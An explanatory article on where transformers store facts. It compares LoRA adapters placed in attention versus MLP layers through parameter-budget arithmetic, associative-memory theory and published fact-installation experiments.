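# Installing facts with LoRA: what placement in attention or MLP layers reveals about where transformers store knowledge

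## Transformer components, LoRA adapters and what it means to store a fact

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a language model by training a small addition to some of its weight matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* to save money, since training and storing a small addition for each task costs much less than retraining and storing a separate copy of a 175-billion-parameter model. Researchers have since also used LoRA to study models. Because they choose where the addition goes, they can teach a model the same facts through one kind of component or another and compare the results.

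A fact here is a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Installing a fact means training or editing the weights until the model gives the new object when prompted with the subject and relation. Experimenters prefer facts that the model cannot already know, or that contradict what it learned. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one dataset of each kind: a phone book of fictional people, and a collection of false statements such as "Paris is in Italy".

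A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has two main kinds of component that could store such a fact, attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which some papers call feed-forward networks or FFNs. The common hypothesis is that MLP layers store facts and attention routes information between positions. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) attribute this hypothesis to earlier work in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) uses it to interpret adapters trained on documents as factual memory in the MLP.

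### One prompt through a transformer block

A transformer splits the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (for simplicity, each word here is treated as one token), and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layer 3's output remains available to layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

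Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks in a row, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, write out the block as a sum, which comes to two additions:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Norm rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range. The rest of the block is easiest to follow at the last position, "in", because the model predicts the next word there.

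Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each with two pairs of matrices that do different jobs. One pair, the query-key matrices W_Q and W_K, determines how much each position draws from itself and each earlier position. The head multiplies the vector at "in" by W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position up to and including "in" by W_K to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, is a score. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the query at "in" matches the key at "Tower" well, most of the weight falls on "Tower". Positions cannot draw from later ones, so "Eiffel" receives nothing from "Tower".

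The value-output matrices, W_V and W_O, decide what the head carries. W_V turns the vector at each position into a value. The head averages the values using the attention weights, W_O converts the average back to the full width of the stream, and the result goes into the running vector at "in". With j running over the positions and a_j for the attention weights, the head adds

W_O Σ_j a_j W_V x_j

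Elhage and colleagues show that a head's two jobs, setting attention weights and moving information between words, can be separated. If the attention weights are recorded in one run and held fixed in a second, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it receives. Changing W_V can therefore alter what the head moves from "Tower" to "in" without changing its attention weights, and changing W_Q can redirect the head to another word without changing any word's value vector.

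Then comes the MLP, which transforms each position separately. In Llama it has three matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

W_gate and W_up each expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The model applies SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function, to W_gate's output and multiplies the result by W_up's output entry by entry (the ⊙). W_down reduces the product to 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the stream. Some researchers interpret MLP layers as tables of keys and values.

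An MLP processes each position separately, so the MLP at "in" can use information about "Tower" only if attention has already moved it there. An MLP could therefore supply "Paris" in at least two ways. It could add information about Paris at the position of "Tower", which a later attention layer would carry to "in". Or attention could first carry the tower's identity to "in", where an MLP would convert it into the city. The value-output matrices could also do some of this conversion as attention moves the information.

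After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector at "in" into a score for each of roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should score highest. To install the false fact that the tower is in Rome, training has to change that final vector so that "Rome" scores highest instead. Changes at many different points along the path could produce this result.

### The LoRA adapter

Let W be any one of these matrices, with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. LoRA replaces it with

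W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Training adjusts A and B and leaves W unchanged. An input vector goes through W as before. It also goes through a side path, where A reduces it to r numbers and B expands those to a full output vector. The model then adds the two results. The number r is the rank. At rank 1, the side path measures its input along a single direction and can only add a multiple of a single output direction. At rank 16, it can use up to sixteen independent directions for the input and sixteen for the output.

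The constant α sets the size of the update, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Back and colleagues set α equal to r in their phone-book and false-statement experiments, which makes the factor 1. Zuo and colleagues used α = 16 with r = 8, which makes it 2.

Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model until training changes it.

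LoRA suits placement experiments because the investigator decides before training which weights can change. Placement here means the choice of matrices and layers that receive adapters. If only the MLP matrices have adapters, training can change only those matrices, and subtracting the update restores the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the investigator has to work out afterwards which changes carry the new fact.

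Restricting where adapters are placed limits only which weights change. An adapter in layer 5 alters the residual stream, so every later layer computes on different inputs, whether or not it has an adapter.

Raschka, in a guide to choosing LoRA layers, points out that codebases name the same matrices differently and that some fuse query, key and value into one. Choosing layers by name can therefore put the adapter on the wrong layer without any error message. Raschka recommends printing every matched module and counting the added parameters by group before training.

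### Why equal rank is not an equal budget

An adapter on one matrix has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters. This number depends on the shape of the matrix, which differs between attention and MLP matrices.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 32 layers, a model width of 4,096, an MLP width of 14,336, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads for Llama-3.1-8B. A Hugging Face configuration file for a compressed copy of the model gives the same numbers and a head width of 128. Four query heads share each key-value head, so the keys and values are each 1,024 wide, a quarter of the width of the queries.

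| Matrix | Inputs → outputs | Adapter parameters at rank r | At rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 4,096 → 4,096 | 8,192r | 131,072 |
| W_K | 4,096 → 1,024 | 5,120r | 81,920 |
| W_V | 4,096 → 1,024 | 5,120r | 81,920 |
| W_O | 4,096 → 4,096 | 8,192r | 131,072 |
| All attention | | 26,624r | 425,984 |
| W_gate | 4,096 → 14,336 | 18,432r | 294,912 |
| W_up | 4,096 → 14,336 | 18,432r | 294,912 |
| W_down | 14,336 → 4,096 | 18,432r | 294,912 |
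| All MLP | | 55,296r | 884,736 |

A rank-16 adapter across all 32 layers has about 13.6 million parameters if placed on attention and 28.3 million if placed on the MLPs. The MLP adapter is 2.08 times as large whenever the two have the same rank.

Adapters can be compared at equal rank (rank-matched) or at about the same number of trainable parameters (parameter-matched). Back and colleagues' placement test on Llama-3.1-8B is rank-matched. They put adapters on either the attention projections or the MLP's linear layers and compared the results at each rank, so the MLP adapters had about twice as many parameters each time. Their capacity experiments show that memorization improves as rank and parameter count increase together. An MLP lead in a test like this could therefore come from the placement, the extra parameters or both.

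Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize*, adjusted the ranks to remove most of that difference. On a small model of 2.2 million parameters, they compared rank 8 on the attention matrices (36,864 parameters) with rank 5 on the MLP matrices (38,400 parameters), a gap of about 4%. In Llama-3.1-8B the counts can be matched exactly, since rank 27 on attention and rank 13 on the MLPs each add 718,848 parameters per layer.

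The size of the correction varies from model to model. In Tan and colleagues' small model, an MLP adapter has 1.67 times as many parameters as an attention adapter of the same rank. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, another model they tested, the ratio is about 3, since a rank-1 adapter on the MLPs (415,000 parameters) is roughly the same size as a rank-3 adapter on attention (406,000). Rank-matched experiments on the two models therefore give the MLP adapter parameter advantages of different sizes.

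Parameter matching goes back to the original LoRA paper. Hu and colleagues froze the MLP layers for simplicity and parameter efficiency and compared only attention matrices in GPT-3. Every configuration had 18 million trainable parameters, which allowed rank 8 on one type of matrix or rank 4 on two. On WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries, adapting W_Q and W_K gave 71.4% accuracy, and adapting W_Q and W_V gave 73.7%. The common practice of adapting only W_Q and W_V comes from this experiment, which did not test MLP adapters or the recall of new facts.

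The right comparison depends on what the experiment is meant to test. Raschka thinks equal rank shows how much extra adapter capacity helps in practice, while similar parameter counts isolate placement more cleanly. Similar parameter counts are better for studying where facts go, although they give the attention adapter more independent directions per matrix, 27 against 13 in the Llama example. The adapters also differ in size relative to the weights they modify. One Llama layer has about 176 million frozen MLP weights and about 42 million frozen attention weights, so at rank 16 the adapter amounts to 0.5% of the MLP weights and 1.0% of the attention weights. No single setting equalizes rank, parameter count and relative size, so a useful report of a placement experiment gives at least the rank and parameter count.

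### Four questions in the word "stored"

Suppose an adapter on the MLP layers has taught the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The question of where that fact is "stored" could mean four things, and different experiments address each meaning.

One question is where a fact can be installed. Placement experiments answer this one directly, by training adapters at several placements and testing whether the model now outputs "Rome". A success shows that the placement can work, but a failure is harder to interpret because the training run may have caused it. Back and colleagues found that some low-rank adapters confined to part of the model failed to train reliably on the phone book.

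In the strict sense, a fact is stored in the weights whose values carry the information that distinguishes it from other facts. The frozen model has never seen an invented phone number, so the digits that belong to each name must be encoded in the adapter, whose location the experimenter chose. The adapter still relies on the frozen model for everything else, such as recognizing names and producing digits. The fact about Paris, however, was in the model before anyone attached an adapter. An adapter that makes the model say "Rome" may simply override that fact downstream, leaving the weights that hold "Paris" unchanged. Nief and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues and by Wang and Veitch that questions whether a successful edit is any evidence of where a fact is stored.

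Readout is the computation that brings a stored fact to the output when a prompt asks for it. It happens at particular token positions as well as in particular layers. Weights in an early MLP might hold the fact and act at the word "Tower", but need a much later attention layer to move the result to "in". Nief and colleagues study readout by running a model with its fine-tuned weights at some token positions and its original weights at the others.

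A component mediates a change's effect when the effect passes through it, whether or not training changed the component itself. For example, an unmodified MLP downstream of an adapter mediates the adapter's effect when it transforms the adapter's output. If the prediction depends on that MLP, interfering with the MLP's output will have a large effect, even though training didn't change its weights.

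The answers differ in an experiment by Zuo and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on each of four datasets (Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming tasks and dialogue), using rank-8 adapters on only the query, key and value matrices. Then they intervened on the output of one attention or MLP block at a time and measured how much the probability of the adapted model's preferred next token changed. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention blocks for 41.6%, and the MLP share stayed between 57.3% and 59.5% on all four datasets. Yet training had left the MLP weights unchanged. Everything the model had learned was in the attention adapters, whose effects reached later MLPs through the residual stream.

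Interfering with an MLP also disrupts work it was already doing before fine-tuning, so part of the 58.4% may have little to do with the adapters. Zuo and colleagues addressed this more directly in a second experiment. They recorded each block's output with the adapters switched off, then substituted one recording at a time into a run with the adapters on. They again found mediation through the MLPs, with two different adapter configurations. The training data were instructions and dialogue, so the study does not locate any facts. It does show how an investigator who had only the 58.4% figure could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had stored its results in the MLP layers.

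## What a low-rank change to each kind of matrix can write

With α equal to r, a rank-1 LoRA adapter adds b(p·x) to the output of one frozen matrix, where p is the single row of A and b is the single column of B. This holds for every matrix, but the model uses each matrix's output differently. A vector added to the output of W_Q affects only the attention scores, while one added to the output of W_down goes directly into the residual stream.

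### Query-key updates

Leaving position encodings aside, the score that position i gives to position j is

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) / √d_h

where d_h is the width of the head, 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-1 adapter on W_Q changes this score by

Δs_ij = (p·x_i)(b·W_K x_j) / √d_h

If the vector at "in" has a large component along p, "in" attends more to every position whose key points along b and less to the others. The 32 query heads in a Llama layer share the same scalar p·x_i, but each has its own 128 entries of b, so one adapter can redirect different heads to different positions. With rank-r adapters on both W_Q and W_K, the product W_QᵀW_K changes by a matrix of rank at most 2r.

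*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) classes the query-key product as a bilinear form, which takes two vectors and returns a number, so the product never adds a vector to the stream. The vectors that the head mixes come from W_V and W_O, which a query-key adapter leaves unchanged. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) point out in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* that a head's output is a weighted average of its value vectors and therefore stays within the region they enclose (their convex hull). Because W_O is linear, the same holds after it maps the average back to the full width of the stream.

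Take a prompt that mentions both the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and ignore every other word. Suppose a head's value-output matrices turn "Tower" into a vector that adds 10 to the score of "Paris", and "Colosseum" into one that adds 10 to the score of "Rome". Listing the scores for Paris, Rome and Oslo in that order, the head produces

0.9 × (10, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 10, 0) = (9, 1, 0)

An adapter that shifts the difference between the two attention scores by about 4.4 (the natural logarithm of 81) reverses the weights:

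0.1 × (10, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 10, 0) = (1, 9, 0)

The adapter changes the answer from Paris to Rome without creating a new answer vector. Oslo scores zero under every weighting because neither position contributes to its score.

This restricts the head's output vector, but it doesn't restrict the winning word in the same way. If both positions also added 6 to Oslo, an even split would give (5, 5, 6) and Oslo would win. *Settling* (2026) similarly points out that an average of valid answers can be a compromise that is not itself valid.

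The argument weakens considerably once there is more than one layer. Elhage and colleagues describe how heads compose, with a later head computing its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that earlier heads have changed. Later MLPs also receive different inputs, and they are nonlinear. Suppose a frozen MLP after the head has a unit that stays at zero until Rome's score passes 5, then adds three times the excess to Oslo's score. With the original weights, Rome scores 1, so the unit stays at zero and the model answers Paris. With the reversed weights, Rome scores 9 and the unit adds 12 to Oslo's score. Paris then scores 1, Rome 9 and Oslo 12, so the model answers Oslo even though training changed only query-key weights.

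*Settling* gives the same caution about its own result, which covers a single average used as the final answer, not a complete transformer. So a query-key adapter in a deep model can change which fact the model produces, but only by selecting among routes through frozen weights. That seems an awkward way to write an arbitrary phone number, but the algebra doesn't rule it out.

### Value-output updates

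A rank-1 adapter on W_V changes the head's output by

Σ_j a_j (p·x_j) W_O b

where a_j is again the attention weight on position j. If p picks out "Tower", the head now adds W_O b to the stream wherever it attends to that word. In the example above, leave the attention weights at 0.9 and 0.1 and change the vector for "Tower" from (10, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 10). The head's output becomes (0, 1, 9), so the model answers Oslo, and no later layer had to help.

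Adapters on W_V and W_O have different limits. An adapter on W_V can use all 4,096 numbers at the source position, but its output passes through the frozen W_O, which gives each head only 128 independent output directions. An adapter on W_O can use only the information that the frozen W_V keeps, though it can write in any direction in the residual stream. In Llama, four query heads share each value, so one change to a value reaches four heads with different attention weights.

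A matrix can act as an associative memory by storing pairs of vectors as a sum of outer products, W = Σ_i u_i e_iᵀ. Multiplying W by a stored input e_i returns roughly the matching output u_i, provided the inputs are close to orthogonal. The value-output matrices can store such pairs with tokens as inputs and answers as outputs.

A fact also includes a relation, such as a tower's city or its architect, and a single head handles relations badly. It carries the same vector from "Tower" whichever relation the prompt is about, unless the attention weights differ. Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind in small attention-only models. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because separate steps determine where it attends and what it outputs.

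### Factual recall with attention alone

Several heads can get around this by adding their outputs together. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a transformer with one attention layer can store a whole table of facts either in its value-output matrices or in its MLP. In their task, each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token scattered among noise tokens, and the model must give the matching answer at the end. The token embeddings are fixed random vectors.

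In the attention-only construction, the query-key matrices direct attention to the subject and relation tokens and away from the noise. The value-output matrices map each of those two tokens to the sum of all the answers it could go with. "France" contributes Paris, the French president and everything else recorded about France, while "capital" contributes every capital. Paris scores highest because it is the only answer in both sums.

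The voting works only because Nichani and colleagues assume that no two relations share an answer. "Born in" and "died in" break that assumption. If someone was born in Paris and died in Rome, both cities get a vote from the person. Both also get a vote from "born in", since other people were born in each city, so the two cities would tie.

Suppose there are S subjects and R relations, and D is the largest number of different answers that any relation has. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the attention-only construction needs a stream width d of at least the larger of R and D, and a total width across heads of at least S + R. With 1,000 subjects, 100 relations and 100 answers per relation, these widths are 100 and 1,100. Their product, 110,000, is close to the number of facts, 100,000.

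The match is much worse with few relations and many answers. For 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 1,000 answers per relation, the same formula gives about a million parameters for 10,000 facts. These sizes are sufficient but not proven to be minimums, and a simpler construction can use fewer parameters in special cases. With a single relation, the model needs only the subject to determine the answer, and one d × d matrix can store on the order of d² subject-answer pairs.

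In the MLP construction, attention only adds the subject's and relation's vectors at the last position, and the MLP converts the sum into the answer. The MLP's hidden width times the stream width must be about S × R, the number of facts, regardless of how many answers each relation has. The hidden width must also be at least the largest number of facts that share one answer. The attention layer must still be large enough to find the two tokens. The proof uses a high-degree polynomial activation function, which ordinary language models don't use.

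Nichani and colleagues also trained models of many shapes from scratch and searched for the largest table of facts each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The number of facts a model could recall grew in proportion to its total parameters. For a table of 1,024 facts, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge attention, or the reverse, and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as the attention layer did not get too small. For a simplified model with linear attention, they proved that training reaches the solution. During training, the model first goes through a stage in which it uses only the relation, so it answers a question about France's capital with some country's capital, not necessarily France's.

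These results show that attention weights can store facts about as efficiently as MLP weights, at least in how total storage scales. The models learned from scratch with every weight trainable, so the theorems do not cover a small adapter added to a pretrained model. They also do not show which kind of weights a large model uses to store facts when it has both.

### MLP updates and the rank-one write

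The original transformer's feed-forward layer has two matrices, and *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes it as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V = Σ_i f(x·k_i) v_i

Each hidden unit i in an MLP has a key k_i, which it compares with the input, and a value v_i, which it adds to the output in proportion to the match. Attention computes its keys and values from the prompt, but an MLP's are weights, so they can supply an answer that isn't in the prompt. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) summarizes an earlier finding that the keys detect patterns in the input and the values represent distributions over the vocabulary. In a Llama MLP, W_gate and W_up together determine how active each of the 14,336 units is, and the columns of W_down are the values.

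The simplest way to install a fact in an MLP is to change W_down, written W from here on. "Key" now means something slightly different: k is the whole vector of 14,336 activations that enters W_down on a given prompt. The matrix currently returns Wk, and the fact requires it to return v. The update must therefore satisfy

ΔW k = v − Wk

Many matrices do. To find the smallest, take one row of ΔW at a time. Its dot product with k must equal one entry of v − Wk, and the shortest row with a given dot product with k points along k itself. Stacking the rows gives

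ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

This change has rank one. It is a LoRA adapter with A = kᵀ and B = (v − Wk)/(kᵀk), so a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix is enough to change one fact exactly. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) derive the same form for a one-layer model in which only the MLP's output matrix can change. They note that it resembles the update used by the fact-editing method ROME, and they use this form to argue that adding two such adapters will not make a model combine their facts.

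For any other key k′, the update adds

ΔW k′ = (v − Wk) × (k·k′)/(k·k)

If k and k′ have the same length, the last factor is the cosine of the angle between them. If that cosine is 0.6, k′ receives 0.6 of the change meant for k.

Suppose k is the key for the Eiffel Tower and k′ the key for the Louvre, with

k = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose W outputs a score of 10 for Paris and 0 for Rome, written (10, 0), for both the tower and the Louvre. To move the tower to Rome, the edit adds (−10, +10) to its scores, making them (0, 10). Because the cosine is 0.6, the edit also adds 0.6 of that change, (−6, +6), to the Louvre's scores. They become (4, 6), so the Louvre moves to Rome as well. With a cosine of 0.4, the Louvre's scores would have been (6, 4) and it would have stayed in Paris.

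A different update of the same rank can avoid the damage. If the row (1, 0) in the update is replaced with (1, −0.75), its dot product with k is still 1, but its dot product with k′ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the output for the Louvre no longer changes. The new row is 25% longer. The update has to get larger as the number of keys to protect grows or as they get closer to k, and if some linear combination of the protected keys equals k, no exact solution exists. In ordinary LoRA training, only the training data and any regularization favor an update that protects other keys. If the Louvre never appears in the data, little prevents its output from changing.

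Adapters on W_up and W_gate are harder to describe. A rank-1 adapter on W_up changes the MLP's output by

(p·x) W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ b )

With an adapter on W_up, the frozen gate scales the entries of b differently for each input, so even a rank-1 change can write in many output directions. A change to W_gate also passes through the SiLU function. An adapter on either matrix can therefore give two similar inputs quite different outputs, which a linear value-output memory cannot do.

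### Fact-storing MLPs

The nonlinearity also reduces interference. Suppose each hidden unit in an MLP multiplies two random linear measurements of the input. Over many units, the cosine between two inputs' hidden activations is then about the square of the cosine between the inputs, so two stream vectors with a cosine of 0.6 produce keys for W_down with a cosine of about 0.36. If the Eiffel Tower and Louvre vectors entered such an MLP, the plain rank-one write would leave the Louvre at (6.4, 3.6), still in Paris. In a value-output memory that read the same two vectors directly, the cosine would stay at 0.6.

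In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this effect to build an MLP that stores facts without gradient training. They give W_gate and W_up random entries, leave out the SiLU, and set W_down to the sum, over all facts, of the answer's vector times the hidden activations for its key. (Hebbian memories are built by adding up such products.) When a stored key comes in, the output is the right answer, which they call the signal, plus small amounts of every other stored answer, which they call cross-talk.

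They track the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score. With F facts, hidden width m and stream width d, the smallest margin is at least

1 − C √( F log F / (md) )

for some constant C, if keys and answers are spread evenly in all directions. Making the MLP four times as wide halves the cross-talk term. The margin stays positive as long as the parameter count grows in proportion to F log F, which matches the information-theoretic minimum. Where keys or answers crowd together, as embeddings in real language models tend to, the MLP needs more parameters by a factor that depends on the crowding.

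To store the same number of facts, the MLP construction of Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the most efficient construction from Garcia and colleagues. That construction needed 6 to 10 times as many as an MLP trained by gradient descent, so training finds solutions with fewer parameters than any known construction.

A positive margin is enough when the MLP receives exactly the key it stored, but in a transformer, attention supplies the key mixed with traces of other words. Garcia and colleagues inserted frozen fact-storing MLPs of increasing width into a frozen attention block. The MLP alone recalled every fact as soon as the smallest margin rose above zero, but the whole block needed a margin clearly above zero to be accurate. Attention also disturbed the key more when the prompt contained more irrelevant tokens. Recalling a fact written into an MLP therefore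 depends on how cleanly attention delivers the subject.

In a further experiment, Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen MLP that stored which author wrote which book, then swapped in a new MLP with 10% of the facts changed. The swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines successful edits, unharmed neighboring facts and correct answers to paraphrases. AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method they tried, scored 0.550. The result shows that facts can sit in one replaceable part, but because the researchers put them there by design, it is not evidence about where a pretrained model stores its facts.

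### How many facts fit in a given rank

An adapter on one matrix needs rank N to produce exactly N specified changes for N keys, if the changes are linearly independent and so are the keys. A rank-16 adapter can therefore make at most 16 such changes. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, derive the error that remains when the rank is too low. If the required change has singular values of 5, 3 and 1, the best rank-2 update reproduces the first two components and leaves an error of 1.

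Placing adapters in several layers relaxes the limit. Zeng and Lee show that in a purely linear network, rank-R adapters on L successive matrices can together match a single update of rank RL. Rank-16 adapters in 32 layers would act like one rank-512 update, though this is only a rough guide for transformers, which are not linear. Hu and colleagues point out that adapters on every matrix, with trainable biases, roughly match the expressiveness of full fine-tuning once their rank reaches that of the original weights.

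However, a language model only has to score the right word above the others, so a low-rank change can store many more facts than it could if outputs had to be exact. Suppose an adapter maps 100 names to evenly spaced points on a circle, and the 100 answers lie at the same angles on another circle. A rank-2 matrix that maps the first circle onto the second gets all 100 right. The correct answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbors score 0.998. Rank alone does not limit the number of facts, but fitting many facts into a low rank can leave margins so small that slight noise in the key produces a wrong answer.

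Real embeddings are not arranged in matching circles, but Nichani and colleagues prove that, for random embeddings, a rank-m matrix of width d can store N associations when md exceeds N by a logarithmic factor. For rank 16 and width 4,096, md is 65,536. The theorem gives a rate of growth rather than an actual count, but 65,536 is far larger than 16 exact changes.

Their low-rank construction also happens to resemble the start of LoRA training. It fixes one factor at random values and takes one gradient step on the other. LoRA's first step likewise changes only B, because B starts at zero, which makes the gradient on A zero. On trained adapters, Back and colleagues found that recall at a fixed rank fell as they added more items, and fell sooner at lower ranks, as we would expect if capacity were finite.

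Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, approach the same question through training examples. They assume that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's outputs respond almost linearly. For N examples and K outputs, some best solution then has a rank r satisfying

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN

With 100 examples and two outputs, rank 19 is enough. At ranks just above this bound, a slightly perturbed loss provably has no false minimum where gradient descent could get stuck. For next-word prediction, the number of outputs K is the vocabulary size. With 128,000 tokens, the bound for 100 examples is about 5,000, more than the width of Llama-3.1-8B. The theorem is therefore more useful for classifiers than for lists of facts, although it suggests that the sufficient rank grows with the square root of the number of examples.

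### What the theory predicts for placement experiments

Attention adapters should be able to install facts, since value-output matrices can act as an associative memory. Zeng and Lee prove that, in a simplified transformer, adapters placed almost entirely on attention can turn one model into any other model of the same size, and so give it any facts the other model has. The rank required is at most half the embedding size, or 2,048 for a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B. The construction also changes the MLPs' biases and adapts two matrices at the very end of the model. It relies on leaving out the residual connections. Without them, everything W_O produces goes straight into the MLP's first matrix, so changing W_O can have the same effect as changing that matrix. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries information around W_O, so the construction no longer works exactly.

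MLPs still look better suited to storing facts, because they can respond to a particular combination of subject and relation, and their nonlinearity keeps similar subjects further apart. MLP adapters may also use their parameters more efficiently. In Llama-3.1-8B, half of an attention adapter's parameters (13,312r of 26,624r per layer) belong to W_Q and W_K, which cannot attach a new output to a word directly. If these parameters contribute little to storage, an MLP adapter should hold more facts than an attention adapter of the same total size. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because W_gate and W_up also use parameters to select inputs.

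These theorems can't establish how large the difference in capacity is, because they ignore constant factors and mostly describe one-layer models with random embeddings. They would not reveal a twofold difference, and the gap that Tan and colleagues measured at a fixed parameter count is of about that order (1.5 times in one comparison and more than four times on Qwen2.5-0.5B).

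## Training the same facts into attention or MLP layers

Only experiments can show how large any MLP advantage is, because theory doesn't determine its size. MLP adapters usually do better than attention adapters trained on the same facts. In most published comparisons, though, the two runs also differed in something besides placement.

### Comparisons at equal rank

Back and colleagues ran the simplest version of this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, using a made-up phone book and false statements from CounterFact, a standard benchmark for fact editing. Each phone book entry is a question about an invented person ("What is the phone number of Jane Doe?") followed by a ten-digit number. An answer counts only if it matches character for character, so the right digits score zero if the model puts the area code in brackets. They scored the CounterFact statements by efficacy, which is normally the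 share of edits where the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. They trained each adapter for 1,500 steps in batches of eight, with ranks from 8 to 64 for the phone book and from 2 to 64 for CounterFact.

The MLP adapters outperformed the attention adapters in every setting, and they generally held more material before recall began to fall. Back and colleagues present these results as curves and do not quantify the difference.

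At equal rank, the MLP adapter has about twice as many parameters as the attention adapter in this model. Because the ranks double from one curve to the next, it is fairer to compare each MLP curve with the attention curve one step up in rank. For example, a rank-8 MLP adapter has 442,368 parameters per layer and a rank-16 attention adapter has 425,984, a difference of less than 4%. Back and colleagues draw their conclusion only for equal rank, so it does not establish that MLP adapters also do better when parameter counts are similar.

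They also used the same training settings for every placement and report no separate learning-rate search for each. This could matter a good deal because some of their low-rank phone-book runs failed to train reliably, and a failed run lowers the curve even if the placement could have held the facts. For the rest of the study, they went back to adapters on all modules, which trained more reliably.

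The same ordering appears when adapters are trained on whole documents. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* trained a separate adapter for each of 20 stories from NarrativeQA and 20 patient records from LongHealth, using Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base model wrote short questions and answers about each 64-word passage, and the adapter trained on those pairs without the passage in the prompt. The test questions came from the original datasets and hardly overlapped with the synthetic ones. Answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order.

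The standard recipe used rank 16 and DoRA, a LoRA variant that splits each pretrained weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, trains the magnitude directly and applies the low-rank update to the direction. With no document text in the prompt, the scores were:

| Adapters on | NarrativeQA | LongHealth |
|---|---|---|
| MLP only | 0.207 | 0.231 |
| All linear layers | 0.208 | 0.221 |

Attention-only adapters did worst, scoring 0.02 to 0.09 below the MLP-only adapters across the two datasets. They probably still learned something, because without the document, the standard adapters improved on the base model by about 0.13 on NarrativeQA and 0.15 to 0.21 on LongHealth. Even a deficit of 0.09 would leave part of that gain.

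At rank 16 on the Llama model, the all-linear adapter has about 48% more LoRA parameters than the MLP-only adapter, but it performed almost no better. If the attention adapters were limited by having too few parameters, the all-linear adapter should have done better than the MLP-only one.

However, the researchers chose their learning rate, 10⁻⁴, in a sweep of the standard recipe, which puts the adapters on the MLPs, and used the same rate for the attention adapters. In that sweep, the best rate with the full document in the prompt was not always the best one without it, so recall from the adapter alone is evidently sensitive to the learning rate.

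### An equal-budget test that separates facts from fluency

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared attention and MLP adapters with the same parameter budget. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 5,000 steps on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with adapters on either the four attention matrices or the three MLP matrices. They don't mention a learning-rate search in their description of the setup.

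Measuring how well a model learns facts is harder with Wikipedia text than with phone numbers, because the model also learns the encyclopedia's style. Perplexity, the usual measure of progress, mixes the two because it reflects how well the model predicts each next word on average. Most words in an article are common, so a model can improve its perplexity considerably by learning the style.

Zibakhsh and colleagues built the Knowledge Retention Test, or KR-Test, to isolate the facts. A stronger language model divides the training text into self-contained passages and writes pairs of sentences about each, one true and one false, with the same style and similar length. In one pair, about a fungus first reported from Turkey in 2010, the true sentence gives its North American range as extending north to Alaska, and the false one gives it as extending only to the southern United States. The fine-tuned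 model is given the shared context and scores each sentence by its total log-probability, counting only as many tokens as the shorter sentence contains. It gets the item right if the true sentence scores higher.

Both sentences about the fungus begin with the same eight words, whose probabilities cancel, so only the endings affect the result. Suppose that before training the true sentence has a log-probability of −22 and the false one −20. Learning the style of Wikipedia might raise both by 6, to −16 and −14. Perplexity would improve, but the false sentence would still be more probable. If training also taught the fact and added another 3 to the true sentence, its log-probability would be −13 against −14 for the false one, and the model would get the item right.

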